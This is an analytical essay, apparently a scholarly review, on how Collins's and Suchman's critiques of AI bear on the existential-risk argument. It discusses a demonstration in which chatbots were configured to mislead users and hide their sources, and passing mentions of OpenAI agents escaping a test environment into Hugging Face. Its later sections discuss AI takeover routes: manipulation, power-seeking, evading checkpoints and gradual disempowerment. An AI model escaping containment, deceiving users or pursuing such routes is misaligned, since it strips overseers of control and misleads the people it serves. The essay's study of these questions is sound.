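*Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) showed how easily someone could make a model misleading. Collins and his four colleagues set up two customised versions of ChatGPT, one for gravitational waves and one for the fine-structure constant, a number that measures the strength of electromagnetism. They gave each version ten papers from viXra, a website for physics outside the mainstream, and told it to treat them as authoritative and not to reveal where they came from. Choosing the papers took about ten hours for each subject, and nobody had to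 retrain the model.

Both versions gave fluent, detailed and wrong answers. The physicists on the team marked them at or near zero, while the ordinary ChatGPT did well on the same questions. The team did not test whether the answers would fool members of the public, and the physicists who marked them had also chosen the fringe papers. But the demonstration shows that a person with no special access can turn a mostly accurate chatbot into a misleading one, and that a user could not see the change.

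This supports the part of the warning about hidden controllers. It gives less support to the idea that models without a controller would dissolve a society's shared beliefs, because the unmodified model stuck to mainstream physics. Developers who train models to repeat the consensus might even draw some people back towards it. Whether models make a society better or worse at recognising the truth would then depend largely on who configures them.

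### Thirteen kinds of failure

In June 2026 Collins, Rob Evans, Paul Newbury and Simon Thorne, a computer scientist at Cardiff Metropolitan University, followed up the 2024 paper by classifying 13 ways in which language models fail. They traced the failures mainly to where the models get their information. Three are failures of reflexivity, meaning models do not assess their own expertise before making a claim. Four concern how models interact with people, and six are simple technical mistakes.

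Cardiff Met's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026) describes two of the ideas behind the classification. The researchers think people acquire a "classroom sensibility" when young, which teaches them when evidence is good enough and when to admit that they are unsure. Models instead have a "response imperative", a tendency to answer whether or not they have a reliable basis.

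The response imperative is easy to test by asking a model questions nobody could answer and counting how often it responds that they can't be answered. The classification does not show how common each failure is, since the researchers gave one example of each kind. They hope the list is exhaustive but invited readers to add to it.

### Knowing what not to read

Collins and Thorne (2026) made a more ambitious argument in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* about how people create knowledge and how models acquire it. They argued that new scientific ideas begin in conversation within small groups of experts, who discard most of them. The few that survive gradually enter print until everyone in the field agrees on them.

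They returned to the laser that Collins had studied in the 1970s. It worked only if the wire between a heavy capacitor and the upper electrode was short. A scientist working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long. Scientists who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the electrode, and their lasers worked even if they did not know why. The explanation, the electrical inductance of the wire, became widely understood only later. A language model trained before then would have learned the circuit diagram but not the habit of mounting the capacitor above the electrode.

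Their main case is a paper by a physics professor who argued that the standard gravitational-wave detectors could not work. Collins had sent it to a small group of specialists in 2014 and asked whether they would follow it up. One of them praised its professional writing, but they all decided to ignore it. From their answers and his own knowledge of the field, Collins listed eight reasons:

1. Their training had taught them to direct their attention elsewhere.
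2. Something about the style was wrong, in a way that was hard to state.
3. They had never heard of the journal.
4. They had never heard of the author.
5. They had never come across this article or a similar one by him.
6. He had little record of scientific achievement.
7. The journal and the paper were "incestuous" in their authors and citations.
8. It was a typical cranky attack on relativity, and physicists had long since lost interest in those.

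Collins gave the first reason and the physicists the others. Collins and Thorne consider almost all of these reasons tacit and think that physicists learn them mainly by talking to one another. They say that models have no access to these conversations, partly because models do not take part in physicists' meetings.

The list supports this less well than Collins and Thorne think. The first two reasons depend on tacit knowledge, but a program with a database of journals and citations could check most of the others. They admit that someone could build an index of self-citation, though they doubt anyone could say where to set the limit. They also admit that a model might arrive at similar criteria from written sources alone.

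Collins and Thorne reply that a statistical filter would reject every radical idea, whereas physicists keep in mind that an unknown author might be right. Yet the physicists rejected this paper without studying it, and one acknowledged "the risk in missing an unknown Einstein". Collins and Thorne also do not report giving the paper to any model. A recommendation of it by models as promising research would have been much better evidence than an argument about where models get their information.

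Collins, Grote and colleagues came closer to such a test. They asked several models to write up a gravitational-wave discovery involving a neutron star far too heavy to exist. Only one or two models identified that problem, and none identified that the detector could not have found such a system. The models lacked expert judgment here, but they had been asked only to write the paper, and a model that follows instructions may do that without looking for errors.

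Other writers dispute whether models lack tacit knowledge. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that they can have it in a sense defined by the philosopher Martin Davies, as implicitly represented rules that affect how a system behaves. This is compatible with Collins's view, because a network could contain the rules of English grammar without belonging to any group of people. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), a paper on science produced by AI, also places collective tacit knowledge in communities, as Collins does. But if Budding is right, a model is more than a record of what people have written, since some of its success comes from structure inside the network.

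### Vaccines, goats and a dead cat

Collins and Thorne tested models on questions where written sources had reached different stages of agreement. In April 2025 they asked a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism. They count 18 models in their text but list 19. Every answer was no, and many mentioned that the 1998 study behind the claim had been discredited. Collins and Thorne would expect this result, because scientists have settled the question and written about it at length.

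Collins and Thorne also treated the answers as a baseline. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, had just promised a large research effort into the causes of autism. They planned to repeat the question to see whether the answers would change if political pressure changed the literature or the companies' instructions.

To get an unfamiliar question, they adapted the Monty Hall problem, in which a car is in one of three boxes and goats are in the other two. A contestant picks box A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens box C and shows a goat. The contestant can then keep A or switch to B. Box A still has a one-in-three chance of holding the car, so the car is in B two times in three, and a contestant who wants the car should switch.

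In 2023 the blogger Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT the Monty Hall problem but made the doors of glass. It still advised switching, although the contestant could see the car. Later versions got this right. Collins and Thorne think that either the models had learned from online discussion of Fraser's puzzle or developers had corrected the answer by hand.

Collins then invented a version with solid doors in which the goats defecated on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly. Collins and Thorne write that how it did this "remains a puzzle", and their explanation does not easily account for it. Perhaps nobody had written about that version before, in which case the model had extended what it learned from glass doors to a different kind of clue.

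In late April 2025 Collins and Thorne gave 20 models and a group of people a new version of the Monty Hall problem, in which the few survivors of an apocalypse play the game. All 20 models advised switching. Several mentioned the apocalypse, but none considered that survivors might prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car without petrol. A contestant who wants a goat should stay with A, the box first chosen, which hides one two times in three, or ask for the goat in the open box. Fourteen people replied, and Collins and Thorne discarded four of the replies. The other ten respondents all raised the possibility that the goat was now the better prize.

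The difference is striking, but the comparison was uneven. The people had just had the original problem and its solution explained to them, so they had good reason to ask why the new version mentioned an apocalypse. Two of the four discarded replies gave no explanation, and one of those was just "yes", the same advice the models gave. Even if none of those four people had thought of the goat, 10 out of 14 people would have noticed something that no model did. Half of the 20 models came from OpenAI and Google, so they were not 20 independent cases. The models' answer was also defensible, because the question does not say what the contestant wants. Some people noticed the goat but got the odds wrong.

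Collins and Thorne describe a failure at the other extreme, which they call overshadowing. People have written so much about some puzzles that a model gives the usual answer even after someone has changed the question. Their examples come from the writer Nikhil Anand, who asked GPT-4o how likely it was that a dead cat placed in a box with a radioactive isotope would be alive the next day. The model answered 50%, as in Schrödinger's thought experiment, where the cat starts out alive. Anand also asked how a farmer could cross a river with one goat in a boat that could hold both of them. The model's answer had the farmer going back and forth, as in the old puzzle about a wolf, a goat and a cabbage.

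People make similar mistakes. In 1981 the psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson found that many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that it was Noah. Overshadowing therefore does not clearly show that a system lacks understanding, though the dead cat is a far more obvious change than Moses. Better models might also make the mistake less often, even on altered puzzles that no one has written about.

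### Do models improve only because people write more?

Collins and Thorne's central claim, which they drew from these cases, is that language models seem to be getting cleverer "only because humans are getting cleverer". When people solve a new problem, they discuss it and write the answer down, and models then learn it. Someone who sees only the models would think their reasoning had improved. Since new problems keep coming, there will always be new failures. Models may match doctoral students at reviewing the literature, but Collins and Thorne do not think models match them at original thought.

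Elsewhere in the paper they make a weaker claim. They accept that changes in a model's design, size and training can improve its performance, and say they have identified "a class of apparent improvements" that depend mainly on what people have written. This claim is almost certainly true, and the story of the glass doors is a plausible example. They do not provide the evidence needed for the stronger claim, which is that the other causes matter little.

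They expect models to solve the apocalypse puzzle a year or two after publication, because people will have discussed it. Someone who thinks the models are reasoning better would also expect them to solve it, so their success would not show whether they had improved by reasoning better or only through human writing. A better test would give old and new models the same unpublished problems. If models improve only through human writing, the new ones should do no better than the old.

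### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 comes close to being such a test. The ARC Prize Foundation published it in March 2026 as a set of small interactive environments, similar to simple video games. Players receive no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by acting and seeing what happens. People can solve all the environments. The foundation ranks models on unpublished environments, which it calls "semi-private" because companies run their models on their own computers and the environments could leak.

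| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at release | 0.50% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, harness with OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% |

The scores come from the foundation's own reports, and the first is the corrected figure it gave in April. A harness is the software that passes information to a model and manages what stays in its context. The last two rows show the same model on the same day, so the difference between them is not progress over time. The Next Web stressed this point in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (September 2026), and the foundation treats 62.7% as the figure comparable with other models' scores.

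The March score fits Collins and Thorne's argument very well, since models that could pass professional examinations failed almost completely at something new. The later scores don't fit their stronger claim. Nobody had written out solutions to the unpublished environments, and people did not become a hundred times better at such games between March and September. Companies may have trained their models on similar games, but that would be a change in training, not in human writing. Collins and Thorne could credit some of the intelligence to the OpenAI engineers who designed the memory features, but the model still had to find the rules of each game for itself.

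The result does not show that models can do what the gravitational-wave physicists did. Each environment has fixed rules and a definite goal, though the player does not know them at first, and no group of people has to agree on what counts as winning. The foundation does not claim that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence. The score also does not show how a model would answer the apocalypse puzzle, which depends on knowing what people value when food is scarce.

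### The mathematics claimed for OpenAI's models

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem is whether the standard equations for fluid flow in three dimensions always have smooth solutions, or whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Many mathematicians criticised OpenAI's claim. The prize rules require a proof to be published and then allow at least two years for mathematicians to accept it, so the institute could not decide on the claim before 2028.

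On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI said that many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. It warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. A Lean check is very strong evidence that a proof is correct, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians take it to mean, and decide whether the result is new and important. Outside mathematicians had not had time to do this for 722 papers on the day of publication.

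Days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Collins argued in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* that such results did not threaten his position. In a "closed space", he wrote, where the data are clean or the rules are fixed, machines can make discoveries that people have not made and perhaps could not make. His examples were chess, mathematical problems and predicting how proteins fold. Much of science is different, because scientists first have to agree on what counts as data. An AI program called BACON supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion in the 1980s, but its programmers had given it data that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to establish which patterns were there to find.

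Collins and Thorne had already made this exception before OpenAI's claimed proof, in the paper that *Synthese* accepted in February 2026. They said that machines could contribute to "hypernormal" sciences such as molecular biology, where researchers agree so completely on methods that only time and resources limit the work. But research mathematics does not fit this description well. Mathematicians had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for decades, and many expected that it would need new ideas. If the model's proof is right, either mathematics at this level takes less creativity than mathematicians thought or the model has some creativity.

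Collins's exception is also hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that even school algebra rests on tacit knowledge. He and Thorne fall back on another of his old arguments, that a machine can copy whatever people already do mechanically. This describes checking a proof well, but it is less convincing as a description of finding one.

The mathematical results do not yet refute the narrower claim about science, because a proof does not require deciding which measurements to trust. They do count against Collins and Thorne's broader claim that models fail as soon as people ask new kinds of questions not discussed in writing. A model cannot have copied a proof that nobody had found, so if even a few of the computer-checked results prove to be new, the broader claim is false as stated. The models may still have taken their techniques from human papers, as human mathematicians do.

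The 722 manuscripts also illustrate the skill Collins admires in physicists. Somebody has to decide which of them deserve a careful reading without the usual clues about the author and the journal.

### Analysts and forecasts

Collins and Thorne say that their arguments "are not proof against tomorrow's unforeseeable developments", because they are "analysts not prophets". They accept that AI has achieved many things that critics had called impossible. They add that the industry always seems to expect human-like intelligence within a few years, so a critic who accepted its forecasts could only wait.

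The admission is reasonable for their experiments, which covered particular models in April 2025. But it leaves little support for their forecast that language models are "not going to exceed human understanding", because if they cannot foresee what developers will do, they cannot rule out models that exceed it.

Collins had already defended his way of arguing in 2024, after an anonymous referee called the paper about ChatGPT out of date because a newer version had not attributed any made-up books to him. He replied that the developers might have added a check against a list of real titles without removing the general tendency to make things up. If they had found a deeper solution, he wanted to know how it worked. He conceded that he was not up to date with the technology and wished he understood the transformer, the network design behind these models.

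Collins suggested that outside critics should act as a "red team", the people an organisation asks to attack its plans. He wrote that it is useful for them to say builders will "never" manage something without socialisation, because everyone learns something if the critics prove wrong. This is a good way to direct research, as long as the critic says beforehand what would count as being wrong. But anyone who reads "never" as a forecast will misjudge what machines are about to do.

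Collins and Thorne regard speech as the main thing that models lack, but think models can now handle it or soon will. They imagine a model joining the gravitational-wave physicists and learning from their conversation, as Collins did. Like him, it would still lack a general training in physics, so they think it would need structured exposure to a series of groups, as people get when they grow up. They suggest trying this as an experiment. They also warn that feeding models unlimited conversation would be dangerous, because scientists control who takes part in their discussions, but nobody would control what the models heard.

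## Did the critics answer the existential-risk argument?

Collins and Thorne forecast that language models will not exceed human understanding. If they are right, language models are unlikely to make premise 1 of the existential-risk argument come true. But a critic can cast doubt on one premise without answering the argument it belongs to. To answer it, a critic has to do four things:

1. State the premises in a form their supporters would accept.
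2. Say which premise is wrong.
3. Give a reason that would still hold if machines became more capable.
4. Deal with at least one reply that a supporter would make.

The third condition matters because the argument is about systems that nobody has built yet. An objection that relies on machines being unable to hold a conversation fails once they can. A claim about the limits of machines can meet the condition if the reason for it also applies to future designs.

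The existential-risk argument has five premises: AI systems may come to outperform people at the tasks that confer power; they may pursue goals nobody intended; most goals give a system reason to gain resources and avoid correction; competition pushes developers to deploy such systems too early; and people could therefore lose control permanently. Suchman and Collins were usually writing about other subjects and had no obligation to discuss extinction. Critics can reasonably raise a different question, which may be a better one. It would be disappointing, though, if they repeated an old claim about what machines cannot do as if it settled the matter.

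### Suchman on superhuman machines

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published a letter in which thousands of AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on autonomous weapons. Suchman signed it, as did Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, who had both warned that AI might threaten humanity's survival. In *Intervening in the 'rise' of the lethal autonomous weapon*, Suchman (2015) complained that the press had illustrated the story with "endless screen shots" from a Terminator film. She wrote that the signatories were worried about "the more mundane progression of increasing automation" in weapons, not a sentient robot, and especially about software that picks out categories of people as legitimate targets.

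Suchman also gave a reason to act early, which she took from the French sociologist Michel Callon and called "irreversibility". The more money and political credit governments and companies put into a project, and the more they build that depends on it, the harder it is to dismantle. This is relevant to premise 5 because it explains how people could fail to recover control even if no machine resisted them, however intelligent the machines were. But something can be hard to undo without being permanent. Leaded petrol took decades to phase out, but by 2021 no country still sold it for cars. Suchman used the idea to argue for banning one class of weapon before armies came to rely on it, and did not extend it to AI in general.

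When Hendrix raised Bostrom's idea of superintelligence in 2021, she replied that many people in the field doubted AI would ever exceed human capacity, but she gave no reason for their doubt.

Suchman said more in *Henry Kissinger, Machines of War, and the Age of Military AI Hype* (2023), an episode of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, which Bender hosts with Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute. They recorded it seven weeks after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, but nobody mentioned extinction. They discussed a *Wall Street Journal* article in which Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher predicted that machines would "evolve far faster than our genes will". Bender said the project of building something "superhuman" lay behind the article, and Suchman agreed. She said the article put nations and machines into one evolutionary race in which technology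 succeeds humanity, and that people had long used such stories to rank some human beings below others.

This is a good objection to Kissinger and his co-authors, and it also counts against Russell's gorilla analogy, which ranks species by intelligence. It does not count against Carlsmith's version, because a system could beat people at hacking and military strategy without being the next stage of evolution. Suchman also objected to the article's claim that machine learning had "already exceeded any one human's knowledge", because it ignored every kind of knowledge outside the authors' own tradition. She may be right, but premise 1 could still be true, because a system can outdo people at particular tasks without knowing everything they know.

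By 2025 she seems to have credited the machines with more ability. According to the magazine's introduction, she said in an interview for The Signal's *Terminators* that autonomous weapons might prove very effective and could outgun even the best-trained soldiers. She said the problem was that they shoot whatever they have been trained to shoot, which is more dangerous in a crowded street than when the target is a tank. Premise 2 describes a capable system that does the wrong thing, so her remark supports part of the existential-risk argument, although she was talking about civilians in war.

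### Collins on the singularity

Collins argued against a different opponent, whom Timms identifies as Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil predicts that machines will exceed human intelligence by 2045, a moment he calls the singularity and looks forward to. The arguments of Bostrom, Russell and Carlsmith do not depend on such a date, and Carlsmith's does not even require a machine that is better than people at everything. Showing that Kurzweil is too hopeful therefore does not answer most of their case.

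In *Artifictional Intelligence*, Collins called the Surrender the "greater present danger". The word "present" makes the claim easier to defend, since in 2018 people were deferring to bad software and no computer was threatening to enslave them. But it also leaves open which danger will be greater later. To dismiss the danger from future machines, Collins needs his other argument, that machines cannot match human intelligence without joining human society.

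He spoke most fully about the singularity in his interview with Richards. He accepted that computers might build cleverer computers, but he saw no reason to expect them to become cleverer than people. Nobody knows how to build the human sensitivity to context into a machine, he argued, because "we don't know how we do it" ourselves.

The inference fails, because engineers have already trained networks to do things that nobody knew how to specify. People could not write down the rules for recognising a face or for deciding what "it" refers to in a sentence about a suitcase, but programs learned to do both from examples. Evolution also produced sensitivity to context without understanding it. Collins would need to show that this particular ability cannot arise from training, which is much harder to support than his remark suggests.

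He then asked why very clever computers would want to enslave or wipe out human beings. He blamed James Bond for the idea and suggested that the computers might turn out like the calm, contemplative monks of Tibet. Since computers learn from human society, he saw no particular reason to expect vicious ones unless people taught them to be vicious.

This is the closest Collins came to answering premise 3, but he answered a weaker version of it. The premise does not require clever beings to love power, because resources help with peaceful goals too. Collins's own example illustrates this. Before the 1950s, Tibet's great monasteries owned a large share of the farmland, and monks held many of the highest government offices. The monks may well have been contemplative, but their monasteries needed food, buildings and protection.

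Collins's reassurance about teaching also fits badly with his other work. He counted the racism and sexism that programs pick up from the internet as evidence that they can be socialised, and in 2024 he argued that language models have no moral compass. If models absorb whatever people have written, they can become vicious without anyone setting out to teach them to be. A supporter of the existential-risk argument could cite Collins in favour of premise 2.

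Collins came nearer to sharing the worry in his 2021 article, where he called it "probably sensible" not to build a society of machines. His later warnings are about people misusing AI. In April 2026 he and his colleagues rejected the idea that language models have "general artificial intelligence", the ability to be an expert in any field, arguing that expertise depends on knowing which colleagues to trust. They warned of "malignment", in which someone deliberately adjusts a model to mislead its users. They pointed out that developers who can remove harmful material from a model can also insert it.

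### How the main texts fare

None of the main texts does all four things. The numbers in the third column are those of the premises in the existential-risk argument.

| Date | Text | Premise touched | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Suchman on signing the weapons letter | 5 | Changes the question to automated killing |
| 2016 | Suchman's testimony in Geneva | 1 | Repeats capability scepticism |
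| 2016 | Suchman and Weber on autonomy | 5 | Changes the question to who can answer for a death |
| 2018 | Collins, *Artifictional Intelligence* | 1 | Repeats capability scepticism, then changes the question to the Surrender |
| 2018 or later | Collins's interview with Richards | 1 and 3 | Repeats capability scepticism on 1, engages with a weak version of 3 |
| 2021 | Suchman on the security commission, and her interview with Hendrix | 4 and 1 | Changes the question on 4 to who creates the race, repeats capability scepticism on 1 |
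| 2023 | Suchman on the "thingness" of AI | None directly | Changes the question to what "AI" refers to |
| 2023 | Suchman on Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 | 1 | Changes the question to who benefits from stories of progress |
| 2024 | Collins on ChatGPT | 1 and 2 | Repeats capability scepticism on 1 in a milder form, supports 2 |
| 2025 | Suchman in The Signal | 2 | Changes the question to civilians, and grants that the weapons may work well |
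| 2026 | Collins and Thorne | 1 | Repeats capability scepticism, limited to language models |
| 2026 | Collins and colleagues on fringe physics | 1 | Repeats capability scepticism, then changes the question to people who manipulate models |

Suchman's account of the arms race comes closest to meeting the test. She said what was wrong with each of the commissioners' premises, and her claim that talk of a race helps cause it would hold however much machines improved. But she was answering the premises of a commission that wanted to go faster, and she did not address Dafoe's reply that competition can force the outcome anyway. Collins's interview is on the right subject, but he gives weaker reasons.

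The results depend partly on how strictly one reads the third condition. Collins believes his reason covers every future machine, since any machine that has not been socialised will lack something. He would say that he met the condition in 1990. But he has several times had to change his account of what unsocialised machines lack.

### The old claims in their new forms

*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* follows one claim through Collins's work on expert systems, deep learning and language models. Collins stated it in the slides for a 2016 lecture, writing that computers would not mimic human performance "until they can be embedded in social life".

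Collins's principle has stayed the same for 36 years, but the evidence for it has changed. In 1990 the knowledge machines lacked was what any competent member of a society knows. By 2018 the examples were ordinary sentences about trophies and cricket. By 2026 the best examples came from the front line of gravitational-wave physics, which very few people understand either. Collins has also become more careful. He and Thorne write that models "cannot or do not currently" have access to experts' talk, and "do not currently" allows for change.

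Each time the critics restate the claim, they concede abilities they had previously denied, and the question for premise 1 is which abilities are still in dispute. Carlsmith's list of tasks that confer power includes both scientific research and hacking. Judging which physics papers to ignore matters for scientific research but much less for hacking.

Suchman repeatedly claims that machines work only in worlds that someone has closed off for them. The claim applies both to the photocopier's few sensors and to the fixed data formats in her 2016 testimony. In a conversation for the AI Now Institute's *What is AI?* she said that neural networks find patterns in "a kind of closed or self-contained world" of data, and that robots have succeeded where their surroundings were effectively closed too. Her examples were the automated assembly line and the Amazon warehouse, where people have rearranged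 the building to suit the robots and do the tasks the robots cannot.

The claim describes warehouses well, but it fits language models less well because anyone can type anything into them. The Hugging Face incident also poses a problem for the claim, since the agents got out of the closed world that OpenAI had built to test them.

In the same conversation, Suchman also argued that as software processes signals faster, the chances for people to ask where the data came from "basically disappear". This argument comes from her work with Weber on configurations, and unlike her remark about closed worlds, it does not get weaker as the software improves. Suchman has been making both arguments, and the one about human judgment has held up better than the one about machines.

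### Would a lack of human understanding defeat the argument?

Even if Collins is right that no machine will ever understand people as another person does, the existential-risk argument might survive. Russell argues in *Human Compatible* that competence is what matters. He asks the reader to imagine examining a program and finding that it will form and carry out a plan that destroys humanity, much as a chess program forms a plan that defeats its opponent. Learning whether the program is conscious would not change that prediction.

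Collins can agree with all of that. He has said that the lack of consciousness is not what is wrong with language models. Baum wrote in his review that what matters is how a program represents a concept, not whether it "understands" in the sense of being aware. Someone who says that a translation program does not understand cricket may mean that it has no experience of cricket, which is irrelevant to Russell's argument. Or they may mean that it has no working model of cricket and will therefore get things wrong, which is a claim about competence.

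Collins sometimes shifts from what machines can do to whether they think as people do. When Richards asked him about Watson, the IBM program that beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, he said that it was impressive but not humanlike, because it worked by "brute force", like the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. This would be a good objection to premise 1 if the premise said that machines would think as people do, but Watson won regardless of how it worked.

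The best answer available to Collins and Suchman keeps to competence. It runs as follows:

1. To take power from people and keep it, a system has to persuade them, deceive them, hire them, threaten them and predict how they will react.
2. Doing this reliably requires a good grasp of what people mean, whom they trust and what they will find odd.
3. Only socialisation gives anyone that grasp.
4. A machine without socialisation will therefore fail at taking or keeping power.

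This is a serious argument because persuasion and political strategy are on Carlsmith's own list. It would also explain why a system could excel at mathematics yet pose no danger to a government. Collins's story about Joseph Weber shows how hard it can be for an outsider to judge whom a group takes seriously, and a machine trying to influence physicists would need to make such judgments about them.

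Each step has a weakness, however. The first is doubtful for some kinds of power. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without having to win anyone's trust, although people did contain them afterwards, and social skill would matter most in dealing with people who have noticed. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, describes a more extreme case. (Blake Richards, a computer scientist at McGill University, is a different person from Collins's interviewer.) In the Late Devonian period, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and is thought to have helped cause a mass extinction in which three-quarters of species disappeared. The paper uses this example to show that superior intelligence does not decide which species survive, but the example also shows that something with no understanding can be deadly.

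The second step requires more than a manipulator needs. A swindler does not have to understand everyone, because a few victims in a thousand are enough. GPT-4.5 could already pass for a person in Jones and Bergen's short conversations. A system caught in half its attempts could still do well if it made many attempts and lost little when it failed.

Collins himself has supplied the best objection to the third step. Since 1990 he has argued that people repair what machines get wrong, usually without noticing. A machine trying to recruit people would benefit from this habit, because they would make sense of its clumsy messages. Even ELIZA fooled some of Jones and Bergen's interrogators. The habit makes up for part of the machine's lack of social understanding, which Collins relies on. The machine could also pay people who have the standing it lacks to act on its behalf.

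The answer therefore gives a reason to doubt a sudden takeover, especially by a system that has to fool well-informed people for a long time, but it does not show that one is impossible. Collins and Thorne have themselves weakened the answer by accepting that models may soon be able to take part in spoken conversation.

Carlsmith originally put premise 1 at 65% and catastrophe at roughly 5%. If Collins's scepticism about machine capability persuaded him to cut premise 1 to 6.5% and left his other estimates unchanged, the risk of catastrophe would fall to about 0.5%. That is still one chance in 200, far more than most people would accept from a power station. To make the risk negligible, a sceptic has to be very sure of the limit on machines, and the record of such limits since 1990 does not encourage that much confidence.

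Other dangers do not depend on premise 1. Bishop, in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, thinks that Hawking was wrong to be so concerned about the singularity but right to see an existential danger in the widespread use of autonomous machines. Richards and colleagues think that flawed, not very intelligent AI is more likely than a superintelligence to kill millions of people, for example if someone connects it to nuclear weapons. Suchman's worry about "launch on warning" is of this type. On this view, giving machines control is more dangerous when they understand less.

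### Critics who grant superintelligence

Richards and colleagues, who wrote after the Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023, come much closer to passing the test. They think extinction by a superintelligent AI is very unlikely, and they consider superintelligence itself a doubtful concept. For the sake of argument, though, they suppose that someone builds an AI better than people at almost any cognitive task, and they ask how it would kill everyone.

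They find that when one species has wiped out another, it has competed with it for resources, hunted it, or altered its surroundings. They argue that an AI could not easily do any of these, because people provide its electricity, chips and networks. To do without people, it would need automated mines, shipping, power stations, chip factories and data centres, and the logistics connecting them. Each major step towards that would be a "checkpoint" at which people could see what was happening and stop. Until it had all this, a superintelligence would have reason to look after humanity, because it would need people as much as people need oxygen-producing plants.

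Their reason would hold even for a more intelligent program, since it would still need electricity. They also consider the objection that the AI might manipulate people into building the power stations or using the weapons for it. They answer that training and software can help people resist manipulation, as they do with phishing emails. This is the weakest part of the article, because the AI they have supposed is better than people at almost everything, presumably including persuasion. Training that helps people spot a careless swindler may not help much against such an AI.

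The comparison with plants is less reassuring than the critics intend. People need plants, yet they have cleared about a third of the world's forests since the last ice age. Farmers look after wheat carefully, but wheat does not control anything. Premise 5 is about humans losing control, and they would have lost it if AI kept them alive because they were useful.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed three objections common in the press. The first is the distraction charge, although Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are evidence against it with respect to individuals' concern. The second, which the paper calls the argument from human frailty, is that the danger comes from people who misuse AI and not from AI itself. The third is the argument from checkpoints.

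Suchman, Collins and their readers come closest to the argument from human frailty. Timms replied to Collins that the real danger was the power computers give to people in large organisations. Collins's "malignment" requires a malicious person, and most of the harm Suchman describes in Gaza followed from decisions by commanders. This is a persuasive account of present harm, but it proves little against the existential-risk argument, which already includes, as premise 4, the claim that people will make bad decisions under pressure. Both claims could be true, in which case human frailty would be one cause of the catastrophe.

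The argument from checkpoints is stronger because it bears directly on premise 5 and does not rely on machines staying stupid. But it depends on people recognising a checkpoint and being willing to stop there. If automating each mine and port makes money for whoever does it, people may pass every checkpoint without deciding to hand over control.

### The Surrender and gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, described how that could happen. They were writing against the usual picture of a sudden takeover. In their argument, people lose control through a great many small delegations, and no AI has to plan it:

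1. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they depend on people to work, buy, create, pay taxes and fight.
2. AI may become a cheaper or better substitute for people in more and more of these roles.
3. As it does, institutions have less need to keep people content, and voting and consumer choice lose some of their force.
4. Anyone who refuses to substitute AI for people risks losing to competitors who do.
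5. Losses in one area speed up losses in the others, until people can no longer reverse them.

The first step is easiest to see with soldiers. In Petrograd in 1917, the garrison refused to keep shooting at crowds and joined them, and the tsar abdicated within days. The crowds could not have won over an army of machines that obeyed orders.

The Surrender, in which people defer to computers that understand less than they do, looks similar to the loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. In both, people give up control bit by bit without being forced, and the machines need not want anything. Collins's fear in 2024 that models would come to shape people's values is close to their account of culture.

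As machines improve, the Surrender covers fewer cases, but gradual disempowerment becomes more likely because a better machine is a better substitute for people. Someone who had learned from Collins to fear only stupid computers would therefore not worry about machines capable enough to concern Kulveit and colleagues.

The remedies differ too. Collins wants to inform people, and in 2026 he and his colleagues called it "vital" to correct as many people as possible about what computers can do. Knowledge helps someone who trusts a chatbot too much. It helps little when a manager knows exactly what the software gets wrong and installs it anyway because a rival has halved its costs. Nor would it have helped the airline clerk much, since she could already see that Harry was Harold but her employer no longer needed her to use her judgment.

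Collins's scepticism does count against gradual disempowerment in one respect. If machines always need people to repair their output, employers and governments have to go on bargaining with those people. But Suchman describes a warehouse where the people are indispensable for now and still have very little say in how it works. She calls them "peripherals" for the machines, who fill the gaps that the robots leave.

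Several of Suchman's other ideas would strengthen Kulveit and colleagues' case. Her idea of irreversibility explains why delegations are hard to take back. Her account of configurations explains how a person can approve every decision without controlling any of them, as the officers who reviewed Lavender's lists described. She has also argued that control over force should include the power to refuse, as Katharine Gun did when she leaked the memo about Iraq. Software that replaced Gun would not have leaked it. Suchman did not present these ideas as a route to permanent loss of control. She would probably also object that "humanity" is too broad a term for those who would lose power, since the systems' owners would gain power for a long time before they lost any.

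Gradual disempowerment has its own weak points. It assumes that machines can replace people across most of the economy, which is premise 1 in another form. It also assumes that voters and courts will not stop the process while they still can, but governments have often protected people the market no longer needed, such as pensioners. Its least supported claim is that the loss of human power would be permanent, and permanence is also the least supported part of Suchman's account of irreversibility.

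### Two people and a field

These texts don't show that science and technology studies has no answer to the existential-risk argument. Suchman and Collins became well known for criticising the AI of the 1980s, so anyone who chose them for that reason should expect to find old criticisms of AI in their later work. They also differ from each other. Collins keeps returning to what machines lack, while Suchman's writing since 2016 is increasingly about what people do with machines. She wrote some of it with Sharkey, Weber, Whittaker and others, so it mixes their views with hers.

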